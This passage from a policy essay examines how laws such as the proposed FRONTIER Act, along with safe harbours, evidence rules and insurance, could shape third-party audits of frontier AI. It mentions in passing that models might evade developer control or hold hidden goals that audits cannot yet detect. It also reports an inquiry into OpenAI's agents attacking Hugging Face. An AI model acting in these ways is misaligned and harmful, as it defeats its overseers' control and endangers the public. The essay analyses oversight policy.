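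The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much vaguer. It calls on AI developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards, and an independent board committee oversee the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such definitions, but the complaint is fair, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

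### The federal licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system. Members of both parties introduced it in July, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including mandatory audits.

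Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety plans. The auditor would have to demonstrate competence but would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plans are good enough.

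A new under secretary of commerce could license an applicant only after finding that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. This is the most demanding test of methods in any of these texts, although the bill doesn't mention error rates. The risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control and causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An applicant would need a way to check whether a model tends to evade control, and nobody can yet show that the available methods would reliably detect this.

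An under secretary who read the test strictly might license nobody. Developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence, so licensing nobody would postpone the assessments indefinitely. That is a strong reason to read the test loosely, but a licence granted on a loose reading would imply more than the evidence supports.

Licensed organisations would be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so victims could not recover damages from an auditor that was merely careless. The immunity has one advantage, which is that auditors could try unfamiliar and possibly better methods without fearing a negligence suit for departing from customary practice.

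The under secretary would still have to revoke such an auditor's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation. In the second case, the auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to make the fixes it recommended. Judging auditors by results is better than giving them a list of techniques, but this exception would encourage them to recommend every fix they could think of.

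The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to apply the department's methods for judging such risks before issuing a final order, but only if the department had published any. A secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish them.

States could no longer impose new audit obligations on AI developers, so Illinois's mandate would probably be invalidated. California's laws might remain in force because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire them.

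### How a law could keep an old method in use

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects someone from liability if they met stated conditions. Suppose one condition is that the developer used "best practice", and officials keep a list of methods that qualify. A developer can buy a listed audit or a newer, unlisted one, each for $1 million. It would expect to pay $10 million for accidents after the listed audit and $6 million after the newer one, because the newer audit finds more flaws.

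| | Cost with the listed audit | Cost with the newer audit |
|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $11 million | $7 million |
| Listed audit halves expected liability | $6 million | $7 million |
| Listed audit removes liability | $1 million | $7 million |

The developer chooses the newer audit when the law gives no protection and the listed audit in the other two cases. The listed audit leaves the public with $4 million more in expected harm, and the developer no longer has to pay for all of it.

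The middle row could represent a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which stands unless the plaintiff produces enough evidence against it. The presumption may change little in an ordinary negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless. Its strength depends on what the plaintiff must show to overcome it. If testimony from a plausible expert is enough, the presumption may hardly matter. If the plaintiff has to prove that the audit was inadequate, the presumption may be hard to overcome, because the developer will hold most of the necessary evidence.

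A method can also become entrenched without any list, as Knight and Leveson warned about software engineering. Courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of what reasonable care requires. American courts have traditionally gone further with doctors, letting the profession's customs largely define the standard. If accreditation led judges to treat alignment auditors like doctors, an auditor who missed a flaw would be safer from liability if they had used the usual tool instead of a new one.

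Even a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. According to the Transparency Coalition, state lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework as a baseline for legislation.

Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring companies to keep up with changes to a standard. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow one of several security frameworks. When a framework changes, they have a year to comply with the new version or lose the defence. This stops companies from relying on an outdated version, but it doesn't make the committees that write the frameworks revise them any sooner.

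### Radios on tugboats and error rates in court

Judges have resisted the idea that following industry custom is always enough to avoid liability. In 1928 a storm sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, and the tugs' owner argued that it had done what others did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner. He wrote that an entire industry might be slow to adopt a useful device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

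Under that rule, a developer couldn't escape liability just because its accredited auditor used the usual method. If a better method was available at a reasonable price, a jury could find that the developer should have asked for it. SB 813 allows this argument by making an audit relevant but not conclusive, whereas a full safe harbour would rule it out.

But *The T.J. Hooper* helps plaintiffs only if they can show that the better method worked. Radios were cheap, and everyone knew they could receive a weather report. A plaintiff who blamed a developer for ignoring a new auditing tool would need evidence that the tool would probably have found the flaw, and for most tools that evidence doesn't exist. The rule would therefore protect better against entrenchment if researchers measured the tools' error rates.

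Error rates can also affect whether a jury hears an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method was reliable before admitting the testimony. They can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether the relevant experts accept it.

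An alignment auditor would have trouble answering several of those questions. An opposing lawyer could quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. However, *Daubert* doesn't require a judge to apply every factor, so a judge might still let an auditor with no known error rate testify, as judges did with bite-mark experts for decades after the decision.

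*Daubert* binds only federal courts. Courts in Illinois and California, the two states with new audit laws, put more weight on whether experts in the field generally accept a new scientific method, though their tests differ slightly. An accreditor's approval could become evidence of that acceptance even if the accreditor had never tested the method. It could reduce this risk by stating on every certificate that it hasn't approved the holder's methods, as Hallam Audit's certificate does.

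Strict evidence rules can also hurt the people a bad audit failed to protect. Someone who says a model's hidden goal caused an injury needs an expert to show the goal exists, and that expert has the same unproven tools as the developer's auditor. If the judge excludes testimony from both the expert and the auditor, a plaintiff with no other evidence loses, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

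### Legal protection or insurance

Fathom has backed a presumption of reasonable care for developers that submit to approved verifiers. The argument is that developers need a reward for joining a voluntary scheme. Lawsuits come years after a developer makes its decisions, juries are hard to predict, and a developer that accepts outside scrutiny in advance can reasonably ask for some certainty in return. Victims could still sue and try to rebut the presumption. Fathom answers the objection about frozen methods by pointing to competition. In praising the FRONTIER Act, it said the bill would license competing organisations, let them "sharpen their methods" and allow the government to revoke a licence when the work doesn't hold up.

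Competition among verifiers may not improve their methods if developers don't want to find flaws. LawAI argues that because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers would have a financial reason to be lenient. A presumption would strengthen that reason, since it would make a clean result more valuable to the developer without making it more accurate.

AVERI, the organisation behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, favours a conditional safe harbour, which a developer would keep only while it met certain conditions. A court can check from records whether the developer gave auditors the access they asked for, reported serious findings and fixed them. It can't easily check whether an alignment audit was good enough to rule out hidden goals. A safe harbour conditional on access, reporting and fixes would therefore encourage useful conduct without requiring the court to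 trust the audit methods, but one that required "best practice" would bring back the official list.

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to choose demanding auditors, since they pay when an audit is wrong, and they could also fund the audits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The credits don't show that METR softened its findings, but funding from an insurer would remove the doubt about whether OpenAI's support influenced them.

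Insurers would care less about the largest disasters than the public does, because policies have limits. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, and the insurer's liability is capped at $500 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's share is $2.5 million. An audit that halved the risk would prevent $5 million in expected damage and save the insurer $1.25 million. If the audit cost $2 million, the insurer wouldn't buy it, even though it would be worth the money to everyone else.

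Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. It responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability at the total. A law requiring AI insurance might need similar public backing, and the government would then share the insurers' interest in knowing whether audits work.

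Insurers are better placed than developers to choose auditors because they pay for mistakes, but they would have to rely on the same weak audit methods. Some might check only whether an auditor was accredited, which would restore the credential's influence. Others might pay for studies of error rates, because an insurer that knew which audits worked could charge careful developers less than its competitors do.

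Neither a presumption nor insurance removes a developer's incentive to commission a superficial audit, since a thorough one may produce evidence that future plaintiffs could use. American courts already have a rule for a similar situation. If a company repairs a dangerous staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because the courts don't want to discourage repairs. Legislators could give similar protection to a developer that promptly discloses and fixes a flaw its auditors found. This would reward auditors for finding problems, and a court could apply it without deciding how much weight a clean audit deserves.
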